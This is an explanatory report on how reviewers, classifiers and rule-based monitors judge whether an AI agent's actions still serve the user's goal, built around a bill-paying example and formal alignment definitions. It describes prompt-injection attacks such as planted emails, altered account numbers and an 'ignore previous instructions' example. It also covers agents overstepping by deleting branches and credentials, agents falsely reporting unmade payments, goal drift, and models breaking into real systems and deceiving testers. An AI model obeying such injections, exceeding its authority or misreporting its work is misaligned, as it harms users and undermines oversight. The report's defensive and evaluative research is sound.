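# Judging whether an AI agent's sequence of actions stays aligned with the user's goal

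## Goals, trajectories and the ways an agent can leave its task

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching files, running commands, sending messages or spending money. It chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. The user usually describes the result they want and leaves the steps to the agent. The user, a reviewer who reads the record afterwards, or a second language model that checks actions while the agent works then has to judge whether the steps still serve that result. This is hard because the request is short, the record is long, and most of what the agent may or may not do never appears in the request.

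Software companies already rely on models for this work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August a classifier would, by default, review its coding agent's actions in place of the user in new sessions on individual and team plans.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works, and most agents follow the same pattern. The program puts the user's request into a prompt, which is the text the model receives. The model then produces either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final message instead of a tool call. One request can lead to hundreds of tool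 calls, and the final message is often the smaller part of the output because the agent may already have changed a lot on the user's machine.

An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its actions and what each one returned. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a list of pairs, (a₁, obs₁), (a₂, obs₂) and so on, where each a is an action and each obs is the resulting observation. A message to the user also counts as an action. Each new action depends on the request, the trajectory so far and any memory the agent keeps from earlier sessions, so a bad result from step 2 is still in the prompt at step 20 and can still do damage there.

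### Paying a bill

Take a user who types "Pay the electricity bill in my inbox and tell me what it cost". If all goes well, the trajectory looks like this:

1. The agent searches the mail for an electricity bill. The mail tool returns several messages, one with a bill attached.
2. It opens the bill, which gives the amount (£84.60), the due date and the supplier's account number.
3. It checks the balance of the user's bank account and finds enough money there.
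4. It pays £84.60 to the account number on the bill. The bank's tool returns a confirmation.
5. It reports to the user: the bill is paid, and it came to £84.60.

The user's goal is the outcome the user asked for, as far as the request and its context show it. Here the user wants the supplier to be paid and wants to know the amount. An action can serve this goal without appearing in the request. The user didn't ask for the balance check in step 3, but few users would object to it, since it only reads a figure and may prevent a failed payment.

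The same request can also go wrong in several ways:

- The forwarded inbox: an email that turns up in the search contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger's address. The agent does so, and then pays the bill.
- The altered account number: an attacker has changed the account number in the bill, and the agent pays the attacker.
- The standing order: the agent pays the bill and then, unasked, sets up a monthly payment to the supplier.
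- The false report: the agent tells the user that it has paid, but it has made no payment.
- The supplier comparison: the agent finds the tariff rather high and spends the next forty steps collecting quotes from other electricity suppliers.

Researchers test agents on tasks very close to this one. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against attacks on agents, a user asks the agent to pay a December bill in which an attacker has planted text meant to send money elsewhere. *GreyZone* (2026) tests a similar attack on a banking assistant built from several cooperating agents, with the attacker's text in the note field of an invoice. Both attacks depend on an instruction to the agent, whereas the bill with the altered account number contains the wrong digits but no instruction.

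Other failures happen without an attacker. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to extract 6,623 instances in which an agent departed from what its user expected. Agents reported actions they never took in 10.3% of the instances, did work outside the task in 7.5%, and exposed information in 2.5%. These are shares of complaints, so they are weak evidence of how often runs go wrong. When the researchers showed concrete scenarios to 73 experienced users and asked which failures they had encountered, the resulting ranking did not correlate with the Reddit ranking. Participants considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice, which is a reason not to leave the checking to users alone.

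### Four causes, one judgement

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

An overeager agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but it does something on its own initiative that the user would not approve. The standing order is one example. Another comes from Anthropic's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the local ones.

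An agent makes an honest mistake when it is wrong about what its action will affect, for example when it takes a shared resource for a test copy. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations, mostly in the belief that these were part of the exercise. The altered account number fits here if one looks only at the agent, which has good reason to think it is paying the supplier. The false report may fit too, for instance if the payment tool timed out and the model took the lack of a response to mean that the payment had succeeded.

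In prompt injection, instructions that someone has planted in a file, web page or tool result redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's, as in the example of the forwarded inbox.

Finally, a misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Such a model could produce any of the bill-paying failures, but they can all happen without one. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this kind of misalignment in practice, and its review of the three break-ins found no evidence of it. However, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found deceptive behaviour and harmful activity by both companies' models during testing. Deception in a test is a good reason to keep misalignment on the list of possible causes, though it does not establish that a model has a goal of its own.

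The supplier comparison fits the list least well, because the agent has lost track of its task without being attacked or putting anything in danger. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that should be ordering ingredients but starts browsing pans and puts a skillet in the cart, with no outside instruction to do so. Researchers use the term goal drift for an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal over a long run. The line between goal drift and overeager behaviour is blurry, because a drifting agent may justify every step as helpful.

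Anthropic uses one check against all four causes because the defence against each is to block the action. Whoever judges an action seldom knows why the model chose it, but can still compare it with the user's request. If the request was to pay the electricity bill, forwarding the whole mailbox to a stranger falls outside it, whether the cause was a planted email, a misread address or a scheme of the model's own. This comparison also helps with causes for which examples are scarce. Anthropic tuned its classifier on overeager actions and honest mistakes, because its internal testing had supplied specific examples of those, and it expects the same comparison to work for the other causes.

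I think of this argument's reach as limited by what the comparison can reveal.

Blocking works for actions that look wrong when compared with the request. It doesn't catch the altered account number, because that payment looks just like the one the user wanted and the fault is in where the digits came from. Blocking also doesn't help the user who got the false report, because the problem there is a payment that was never made.

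### Terms for attacks and errors

In a direct prompt injection, the person talking to the agent types instructions meant to override those of the developer or operator. Siu and colleagues give the example of a customer who tells a service agent to ignore its previous instructions and explain the company's pricing algorithm. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instructions in content that the agent reads during its task, such as an email or a bill. If the agent obeys, it takes a hijacked step, which is an action that serves the injected instruction instead of the user's goal. Outside content can also contain instructions that the user wants the agent to act on, such as "bake at 350°F" when the user has asked it to follow a recipe from a website.

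In this report, a judge is a language model asked whether an action or a trajectory serves the user's goal. Its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks or flags. Its miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of unacceptable actions that it lets through. Both rates matter, because a judge that blocked every action would have a miss rate of zero but be useless. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are unacceptable, and the judge blocks 8 of those 10 and 5 of the other 990. The miss rate is 2 of 10, or 20%, and the false-positive rate is 5 of 990, or about 0.5%, but 5 of the 13 blocked actions were acceptable.

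The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. It measures the agent together with any defences around it, and it depends heavily on how success is defined. AgentDojo, a benchmark that places attackers' instructions in the tool results of banking, travel and office tasks, checks the user's task and the attacker's goal separately. As *Render Before Reading* (2026) explains, the benchmark's strict count requires the agent to complete the attacker's specified goal with the required arguments, so an attack does not count as a success if the agent tries to pay the attacker but gets the account number wrong.

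An attack success rate of zero can hide hijacked steps. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 pairings of task and attack per condition, and no attack succeeded against either model, even without a defence. The paper's own defence, a gateway that checks tool calls against a strict list of permitted ones, still blocked seven calls that served the attacker's goal. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, a false positive that a user paying bills would notice, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80%.

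### Completion, harm and alignment

Whether the agent finished the task, whether it did harm, and whether its actions stayed within what the user wanted are separate questions, and their answers differ in the bill-paying runs.

| Run | Finished the task? | Did harm? | Stayed within what the user wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five steps as planned | Yes | No | Yes |
| Forwarded inbox | Yes | Yes, a stranger has the user's mail | No |
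| Altered account number | No, the supplier is still waiting | Yes, the money is gone | It looks so from the steps, but the user meant a different payee |
| Standing order | Yes | None yet | No |
| False report | No | Perhaps a late fee | No, the user wanted a payment and a true account of it |
| Supplier comparison | Only if the agent returns to the bill | Little beyond time and computing costs | No |
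| Agent stops before paying and asks | Not yet | No | Yes |

Whether an agent has completed its task depends on the state of the environment, and the agent's closing message is poor evidence of that. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that may say it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. An agent can also have good reasons for not completing a task. In a case from *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a web agent found the right holiday rental, reached the "Confirm and pay" page and stopped, because it was trained to stop before entering payment details. This counted as a failure under the standard success measure. The paper adds its own measure, which credits such runs, where every step was correct and within the agent's permitted scope.

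The opposite error, assuming that a finished task was done without violations, seems to be more common. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs by three models on a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as a broken policy or a false statement to the customer. A language model did most of the grading, and the violations vary in seriousness, so these figures are not rates of harm. Some breaches of procedure would not bother any user. For example, *Willful Disobedience* (2026) checked runs with perfect scores on a related benchmark and found that 449 of the 723 violations in Claude's runs were cases of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade.

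Other breaches are disastrous. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents to tidy a folder. Three tidied it but also deleted a file that held the only copy of a live system's credentials. The benchmark therefore tests separately whether an agent completed the task and whether it went beyond what the user authorised.

Users seem to draw the same distinction. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students delegate five everyday tasks to an agent. Participants regretted actions that the agent took without showing them first, even when they rated the output as successful. They trusted the agent least (3.10 on a five-point scale) and most wanted to approve its action beforehand (4.65) on a task that ended with an email to a professor. The sample is small and uniform, but the standing order would probably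 also annoy the user, even though the bill is paid and no money is missing.

An agent can also cause harm while staying aligned with the user's goal. In the three break-ins that Anthropic investigated, each model harmed real organisations while working on its assigned exercise. A user can also explicitly ask for something harmful, and an agent that complies is still on task.

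## Defining alignment for a whole trajectory and for a single action

An agent can leave its task in one step or over many. Forwarding the mailbox is one bad action in a run that was fine until then. In the supplier comparison, no single step looks bad because one more quote is harmless, but after forty quotes the agent is plainly doing something other than its task. Siu and colleagues' framework, published in March 2026, uses one function to judge the single action and another to judge the whole trajectory. It combines these with two further conditions into a formal definition of a secure action. The definition is exact enough to test, and one of its four conditions turns out to be redundant.

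### The functions and the formula

The function H_p takes the user's prompt p and returns the task objective, o₀. For "Pay the electricity bill in my inbox and tell me what it cost", o₀ is roughly that the supplier receives what the user owes and the user learns the amount. H_Tr tests task alignment. It takes the trajectory so far and o₀, and returns 1 if the actions and their results are consistent with pursuing o₀ and 0 if they aren't. H_a tests action alignment. It takes the same inputs plus the next action, and returns 1 if that action contributes to o₀.

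The framework calls these oracle functions and assumes they return the correct answer, without specifying how to compute it. Real systems only approximate them, for instance by asking a language model whether an action serves the request. Siu and colleagues warn that such a judge may be inconsistent, particularly when an attacker has written part of its input. Defining the ideal functions is still useful because people can then debate what the correct verdict is separately from how often a given judge reaches it.

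Let aₜ be the action under review at step t, and Trₜ₋₁ the trajectory before it. With capital letters for sets, the action is secure in its context Cₜ if and only if all of these hold:

1. Task alignment: o₀ ∈ O, and H_Tr(Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1.
2. Action alignment: H_a(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1.
3. Source authorization: for every x in X and every s in L(x), either s ∈ S_auth,t or H_a(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1.
4. Data isolation: for every s in L(arg) and every s′ in D, (s, s′) ∈ R.

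| Symbol | Meaning | At the moment the agent pays the bill |
|---|---|---|
| O | Objectives the agent may pursue at all | Includes paying household bills, excludes building a bioweapon |
| Cₜ | The context: prompt, trajectory, memory, authorised sources and permissions | Everything below, plus the request |
| X | Inputs that acted as instructions for aₜ. A further oracle function, I, finds them | The user's request, and arguably the bill |
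| L(x) | The sources that x came from | The user, and the sender of the bill |
| S_auth,t | Sources entitled to give the agent commands at step t | The user |
| arg | The information that aₜ sends out | The amount and the account number |
| D | Where aₜ sends it | The bank |
| R | Permitted flows, as pairs of source and destination | Must include the flow from the bill to the bank |

### Paying the bill under the formula

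In the run that goes well, the conditions work out like this:

1. Searching the mail. The trajectory is still empty, so H_Tr has nothing to object to. The search serves the goal, only the user's request led to it, and the search terms go to the user's own mail service.
2. Opening the bill. The same holds.
3. Checking the balance. H_a returns 1 if an action only has to contribute to the goal. If the goal has to require the action, H_a returns 0, because the agent could have paid without looking. The framework leans both ways: it defines H_a by contribution, but it rejects a look at medical records during a recipe search on the ground that suggesting recipes doesn't require it.
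4. Paying £84.60. H_a returns 1. The framework treats any input that caused an action as an instruction, so the bill counts as one, and its sender isn't entitled to command the agent. Condition 3 still holds, thanks to its second half.
5. Reporting to the user. The message serves the part of the goal about learning the amount.

In the forwarded-inbox example, the search returns the stranger's email and the agent proposes to send the mailbox out. H_a returns 0. Condition 3 also fails, because the email caused the action, its sender has no authority, and H_a doesn't justify the action. Condition 4 fails too, unless R allows the user's mail to go to strangers. The standing order fails on H_a even though no outsider asked for it.

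Even a perfect function of the action, the trajectory and the objective would not return 0 for the altered account number, because nothing in those inputs shows that the number was changed. Detecting the change would require more information, such as last month's bill.

H_Tr has a different limitation, because Trₜ₋₁ ends before the action under review. When the agent proposes to forward the mailbox, Trₜ₋₁ contains only a mail search, so H_Tr returns 1. It can return 0 only at the next step or later, after the mail has been sent. Only H_a and the conditions on sources and data can therefore stop an action before it happens, while H_Tr can keep the agent from going any further. H_Tr never covers the last action of a run, such as the false report, because there is no later step at which to check it.

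One could append the proposed action to the trajectory and run H_Tr on the result, but the judge would have to guess the action's outcome. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, accept this limit for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their detector judges the proposed action from the instruction, the history and the current screen. In difficult cases, it first uses a language model to predict the action's consequences.

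### Refinement, drift and the single bad action

An agent has to break a goal into parts that the user never mentioned, so H_Tr can't return 0 every time a new part appears. The cooking assistant that ended up with a skillet in its cart was refining the task when it searched recipes, checked the pantry and ordered the ingredients. It looked for the skillet because the recipe recommends a certain brand of pan, and Siu and colleagues count this as drift. The agent has moved from buying ingredients to buying things in general, and is spending the user's money on something the user didn't authorise.

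The skillet helps with cooking the dinner, but buying it counts as drift because it is both a new kind of purchase and a cost to the user. The framework's other cases fit this reading. An agent that extends its debugging to related security libraries is refining its task, while one that starts recruiting researchers when it should be analysing papers on AI safety has drifted. By the same standard, checking the balance refines the bill-paying task, and browsing other electricity suppliers departs from it.

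The paper also distinguishes buying the skillet from a failure of source authorization, because no external source commanded the purchase. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of an instruction as any input that caused an action, since the recipe's recommendation did cause the browsing. The paper concedes that the definition is crude, because influence comes in degrees and the function I can only return yes or no.

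A trajectory can also be aligned when one of its actions is not. The cooking assistant, asked to suggest recipes, turns on the device's microphone and records the conversation in the room. The trajectory is still about recipes, so H_Tr returns 1. The recording might help if somebody mentions what is in the fridge, but H_a returns 0 because a request for recipes doesn't authorise recording people at home.

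H_a therefore depends on both whether the action helps and whether the user's request permits it. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, separate these questions. They call an action aligned if it accomplishes the user's intent, uses only authority the user granted, and is free of an attacker's control. Two actions can then do the same job and differ only in authority, for example when one uses a tool limited to a folder and the other uses a tool that can access the whole account. Using the microphone fails the authority condition whether or not it is useful. However, their wording suits a finished task better than an intermediate step, since searching the mail doesn't itself pay a bill.

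Ning and colleagues require less on that point. An action must serve the user's instruction and not some other directive, have no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and be interpretable as contributing to the task, directly or indirectly. It can be slow, exploratory or unsuccessful and still count as aligned. People can apply this definition consistently. Three annotators labelled 2,264 steps and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But these steps were probably easier to judge than average. Of the 1,000 misaligned ones, 562 followed an attacker's instructions, and the researchers produced many of the others by inserting an unrelated subgoal into a normal run. Agreement may well be lower on harder cases like the skillets.

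### The source condition excludes nothing

Condition 2 requires H_a to return 1. Condition 3 requires either that every source behind the action have authority or that H_a return 1, so any action that meets condition 2 also meets condition 3, even if a source lacks authority. Deleting condition 3 therefore wouldn't change the verdict on any action, although the paper states that all four properties are necessary and that no smaller set would do.

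The paper's own example shows the problem. A user tells the cooking assistant to order ingredients for tonight's dinner, and the recipe page contains the text "use payment method ending in 9876". The agent obeys. According to Siu and colleagues, H_Tr returns 1 because the agent is still ordering dinner, and H_a returns 1 because paying serves the order. They still call the action a violation, since only the user should decide which card to use. With these values, condition 3 of the formula holds, so the action counts as secure unless data isolation forbids the flow. It also isn't an indirect prompt injection under the paper's definition, which requires H_a to return 0.

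Attackers have good reason to exploit this gap. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that leave most of a legitimate result intact and change one part of it, such as the starting time in a workshop announcement. With three attempts per task, these attacks succeeded more often than attacks with fixed, unrelated targets against all seven models, on both language and agent tasks. The difference was starkest for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. On language tasks, attacks with unrelated targets succeeded against it 3.2% of the time, compared with 36.7% for attacks whose targets were incorrect but close to the right answer.

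The obvious repair is to delete "or H_a = 1" from condition 3, so that every instruction must come from an authorised source. This would rule out the card, but also "bake at 350°F" in a recipe that the user asked the agent to follow, and the amount on the electricity bill. Agents need such information. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, took 89 tasks for agents that work in a command-line terminal, removed a necessary detail from each request and placed it in a file the agent would come across, next to an irrelevant instruction. GPT-5.5 made good use of the detail in 85% of the runs that counted, but it also carried out 73% of the irrelevant instructions it saw. Defences against prompt injection reduced the second figure mostly by suppressing the first kind of behaviour as well. (The paper uses "task alignment" for the product of using the detail and resisting the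 distraction, which is a different thing from H_Tr.)

### What a repair would need

One option is to make H_a stricter, so that it returns 0 when someone other than the user picked the card. The formula would then give the right verdict, but condition 3 would still be redundant and the verdict would depend entirely on one judgement. The other option is a source condition that can fail on its own. This condition has to apply to the details of the action, because the user authorised the payment and only the choice of card is in dispute.

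Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, divide the arguments of a tool call, which are the values the agent fills in, into those that untrusted content may set and those it may not. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss, the page may determine the body of the email but not the recipient. Untrusted content may not set recipients, commands or credentials because these determine how the agent's authority is used. A payment card belongs in this group, but so does the account number on an electricity bill, and the rule would block a legitimate payment unless a trusted procedure had certified the number.

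The permitted source of a value has to depend on the user's request as well as on the type of argument. In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) have a model list which tool may supply each critical value. The model reads only the user's prompt and the list of tools, and it does this before any outside content can influence it. A flight code, for example, must come from the flight search. If the agent uses a flight code planted in a hotel listing, the action fails the check even though booking a flight is part of the task.

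Applied to condition 3, this gives a clause with some content: for each critical value in the action, every source that determined it must be one that the user's request permits for that value. Condition 2 stays as it is, and an action has to satisfy both. The new clause would change the verdict on the card and leave the honest cases alone:

| Case | What outside content decides | Published formula | With permitted sources for each value |
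|---|---|---|---|
| "Bake at 350°F" in the chosen recipe | The oven temperature | Secure | Secure, the user left this to the recipe |
| Card "ending in 9876" | The payment method | Secure | Insecure, the recipe may not choose it |
| Genuine bill | Amount and account number | Secure | Secure, the user pointed to the bill |
| Altered account number | Amount and account number | Secure | Secure, and wrong |
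| Forwarded inbox | The recipient and the action itself | Insecure | Insecure |

The altered account number gets through because the bill is the right place to look for it and the attacker has changed the bill. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude this case, along with requests such as "do what the email says". *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, closes part of the gap by asking the user to authorise the exact value before content from an untrusted source can drive a sensitive action. This helps with the altered bill if the user knows the supplier's account number or looks it up.

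Checking the source doesn't make H_a unnecessary. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) defines an argument as safe only if the user's intent authorises its value and its source is allowed for its role. The researchers built 50 cases in which a wrong value came from trusted material, such as the legal team's address from the company directory when the user had asked for their manager. A check on sources alone let all 50 through, while the combined check stopped them all and let 50 matching honest tasks proceed. The researchers supplied the user's intent and each argument's role, so the result supports the rule but doesn't show that a system could apply it unaided. When their software had to infer the roles for tools from other suppliers, it missed about a quarter of the arguments that carry authority.

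All these repairs need a record of where each value came from, which today's agents don't reliably keep. Fan and colleagues inferred these origins automatically for 20 real tools and were right 77.4% of the time.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead judges an agent by what the injected text changed, comparing it with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted content. Suppose a user lets the agent send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an attacker's email reads "send your calendar" and the agent obeys, the agent still counts as secure, because the attacker has learned nothing that an ordinary request wouldn't have revealed. If the email also extracts a password reset code, the agent counts as insecure. The same comparison would expose the planted card, since an agent that ignored the recipe's text would have had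 no reason to prefer that card. However, Dongol's proofs cover only information leaks, and only agents whose plan is fixed before they read anything untrusted, whereas most agents choose each step as they go.

### Which objective the action has to serve

*Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, July 2026), by an overlapping group of authors, restates the four properties in words and changes one of them. Action alignment now means that an action serves the objective the agent is currently pursuing, while task alignment covers whether the user authorised that objective. In the March framework, H_a measures every action against o₀, the objective in the user's own request.

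The two definitions disagree whenever a hijacked agent takes a step that competently serves the attacker's goal. Once the agent has accepted the stranger's instruction, its current objective is to forward the mailbox, so forwarding it passes under the July definition but fails under the March one. Siu and colleagues accept this consequence. In their example, text planted in a document makes an agent delete a file, and the deletion passes action alignment but fails source authorization and task alignment. They add that the pass is not evidence of security and that the properties only work together.

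The paper doesn't use the new definition consistently. In a later example, a help-desk agent is investigating why a user named Bob can't log in. A forged log entry leads the agent to plan to make Bob an administrator, and it runs the command to do so. The paper states that the command fails action alignment because it doesn't serve the investigation. But the investigation was the original task, and by then the agent's objective was to give Bob administrator access, which the command does.

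The July definition is somewhat useful for working out afterwards what went wrong, because it separates an agent that chose a terrible way to pursue the right goal from one that had adopted the wrong goal. If an agent told to free up storage deletes the production database, the paper counts this as a failure of action alignment if the agent was still trying to free up storage, and of task alignment if destroying data had become its aim. Telling these apart requires inferring what the agent was pursuing, as the authors acknowledge, and the record may not contain enough evidence to do so. Their own examples show how small the difference can be. In July, an agent that orders groceries and adds an expensive blender commits a single misaligned action, whereas in March the agent with the skillet had drifted, although neither user wanted the item.

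The July definition is the wrong one to use alone for a judge that must stop actions in advance, and it combines badly with H_Tr. When the agent first proposes to forward the mailbox, the past steps are harmless and the action fits the agent's new objective. Both alignment checks would pass, leaving only the conditions on sources and data to stop the action. Measuring the action against the user's original request avoids this problem and doesn't require the judge to guess the agent's objective.

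### Limits the authors acknowledge

Siu and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and found that each documented attack violates at least one of their four properties. They don't claim that the list is complete, and a new kind of attack might satisfy all four. They also note that actions that pass individually can together create a vulnerability, and that their framework doesn't fully model this. The framework excludes attacks that only overload a system or make it unavailable.

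The framework also assumes one agent working for one user. If the bill-paying agent hands the payment to a second agent, the formula doesn't specify whose request counts as p for the second agent, or which of the user's permissions go with the job. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes that each agent may pass on only the permissions it received, or a narrower version of them. An agent with permission to pay one bill could let a helper pay that bill, but not set up a standing order. The rule takes the user's initial grant of permissions as given, and *DelegateGuard* doesn't claim to solve how to infer that grant from the user's words.

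## What fixed rules can check, and why they do not settle the question

The functions H_Tr and H_a are assumed to return the right verdict. Anyone building a replacement for them would rather write code than ask a language model, because code takes little compute, gives the same answer every time and can't be manipulated by the wording of an attacker's email. A fixed rule is a condition that someone writes in advance and that a program can test on an action or a trajectory without interpreting the goal. Such rules can govern many things, including the order of an agent's actions, and they can outperform model judges where someone has specified the correct result. Problems arise when the only statement of what the agent may do is a sentence like "Pay the electricity bill in my inbox and tell me what it cost".

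### From allowlists to monitors with memory

An allowlist names the tools an agent may call. For the task of paying the electricity bill, it might name the mail search, the balance check and the payment tool. The agent then can't forward the mailbox, and it can't set up a standing order if the bank offers that as a separate tool. But the payment tool is on the list, so a hijacked agent could still pay any amount to anyone.

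Other rules check the details of an action. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentSpec as a language in which a developer writes a trigger, some predicates (true-or-false conditions) and an enforcement action. For the bill, the trigger could be any payment, the predicate could be that the amount is above £100, and the enforcement action could be to block the payment.

A monitor can also keep track of what the agent has done. For example, to enforce the rule "no external message after reading a secret", the monitor starts in a state that allows messages. Once the agent opens a file listed as secret, the monitor switches to a state that blocks every message to an outside address. The agent may still do either action alone, or send the message before reading the file.

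*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea much further with a system that writes a policy as a regular expression, a notation for patterns in sequences that software engineers have long used to monitor running programs. The pattern can require one tool call before another, offer a choice, allow repetition or let two jobs interleave. It can also store what a call returned and test later calls against it. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy stops the agent from paying before it has read the list of invoices, from paying another company and from paying an amount that isn't on the invoice.

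The monitor compares the agent's actions with the pattern as the agent works. Suppose the user wants the agent to forward an Acme invoice to the accounts department and answer a question from Bob. After the agent searches the mail twice, the monitor can't determine which search belongs to which task, so it keeps both possibilities. When the agent forwards a message, the monitor keeps only the possibility in which that message is the invoice.

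Fixed rules can therefore check sequences of actions. A monitor could count how many suppliers' websites the agent visits and stop it after ten, which would end the supplier comparison early. But the same limit would also stop an agent whose user had asked for the cheapest tariff on the market, a task that might need more visits. Code can count visits, but it can't test whether they serve the user's request until someone specifies what would make that true.

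Another limit of monitors, unrelated to goals, is that they can forbid a tool call but can't make the agent do its job. Tiffany and colleagues point out that injected text that persuades the agent to give up produces no forbidden call. The false report also gets past their monitor, because a final message to the user isn't a tool call.

### Where coded checks do well

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, each with a program that inspects the result. People and a model judge also assessed 120 finished runs. The coded checks matched the human verdict on 113 runs, and the model judge matched it on 95. The code can read a spreadsheet's cells directly, but the judge worked from the agent's record and screenshots, and many mistakes are tiny on a screen, such as two words typed into one cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

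The benchmark suited checking by code because it included a task only if a program could check the outcome. The researchers left out 17 tasks with a criterion that code couldn't fully settle. In a diagram, for instance, a program may find the boxes and the arrow but be unable to check whether the arrow connects the right boxes. Both automated methods also worked from the same checklist, so neither had to infer what the user wanted.

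The coded checks needed help from a model too. The researchers ran both the checks and a model evaluator on 450 simple practice tasks and examined the cases where they disagreed. They traced 76 cases to faults in the checks and repaired 68. Agreement with the human verdicts rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

A check on the final state covers only what its author thought to list. If the only conditions listed for the electricity bill are that the supplier has received £84.60 and that the user knows the amount, the run with the unwanted standing order passes.

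Rules can also help an agent before it acts. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied simulated airline customer service, where the booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. An agent can cancel an ineligible ticket and see no error. In tests with a budget model, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting a problem.

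The researchers wrote four gates, small programs that read the proposed call and the current database, then allow or reject the call. GPT-4o mini completed 42.0% of its runs with the gates and 29.6% without them, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 went from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers didn't repeat that test. Success rose because the forbidden changes had caused many of the failures.

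The gates helped most on a task in which the customer lies to get a cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The gate checks the booking record, so the customer's story does not affect its decision.

This worked because the airline had a written policy whose terms correspond to database fields, such as the fare class, the insurance status and whether the passenger has already flown part of the route. Reddy and colleagues make such a policy a condition for using gates. They looked for a second benchmark that met this and their other conditions, but found none. Gates brought no benefit on a retail benchmark whose tools already reject forbidden requests.

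In both studies, someone had already specified the correct state or the policy, but the user with the electricity bill has specified neither. Someone could write down afterwards that the supplier should have received £84.60, but the request doesn't mention balance checks, standing orders or how long the agent may spend looking at other tariffs.

### When the policy ignores the request

LEANGUARD shows what strict rules can cost. Sankar and colleagues write their policies in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions, and the guard decides on each tool call as follows:

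allow ⇔ (at least one permit applies) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (every check ran without error)

Under the last condition, missing information leads to a refusal. A requirement can be that something happened just before, that it happened at some point in the past, or that a condition has held ever since. The guard can apply each of these to a single resource, so that "the agent has read the order" refers to this order and not whichever one it read last.

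The researchers tested five small and medium-sized Qwen models on simulated customer service with a written policy. At least 33 forbidden calls changed the database without the guard, and none did with it. When the guard told the agent which rule it had broken, task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the guard only refused the call, success fell to 68.9%.

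The results on DTap, a benchmark that attacks agents in fields such as travel, finance and medicine, were very different:

| | Seven fields, no guard | Seven fields, LEANGUARD | Telecom, no guard | Telecom, LEANGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections that succeed | 57.9% | 5.9% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Indirect injections that succeed | 22.3% | 3.8% | 13.0% | 1.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% | 75.1% | 75.3% |

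Sankar and colleagues traced why agents failed 1,918 harmless cases with the guard that they had solved without it. In 992 of these, all medical, the guard refused to register the patient. In another 810, the task required a change, such as a booking or a trade, that the session had no permission to make. In 103 cases the guard lacked information, such as what a call would do, and in the other 13 it did not intervene.

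Most of the damage thus came from the permissions, which let the sessions read public data and the customer's own records but change nothing. Telecom was unaffected because its harmless tasks rarely need to change anything. The authors accept that this setup overstates the protection, since an agent that can't make bookings can't make bad ones. A user who asks an agent to book a flight has authorised a booking, but the system did not turn that request into a permission.

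Even this guard let 289 attacks through, though it did not allow a call that changed anything in any of them. The harm was in what the agent told the customer, such as a wrong bill amount or a false statement about company policy.

### The argument against rules

Siu and colleagues and Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, supply the parts of a general argument that rules can't decide whether an agent is serving its user:

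1. The same action can be right or wrong, depending on the circumstances.
2. Nobody can list in advance every permission that a task will need.
3. Requests are too imprecise to fill the gaps.
4. So no set of fixed rules can separate the actions that serve the user's goal from those that don't.

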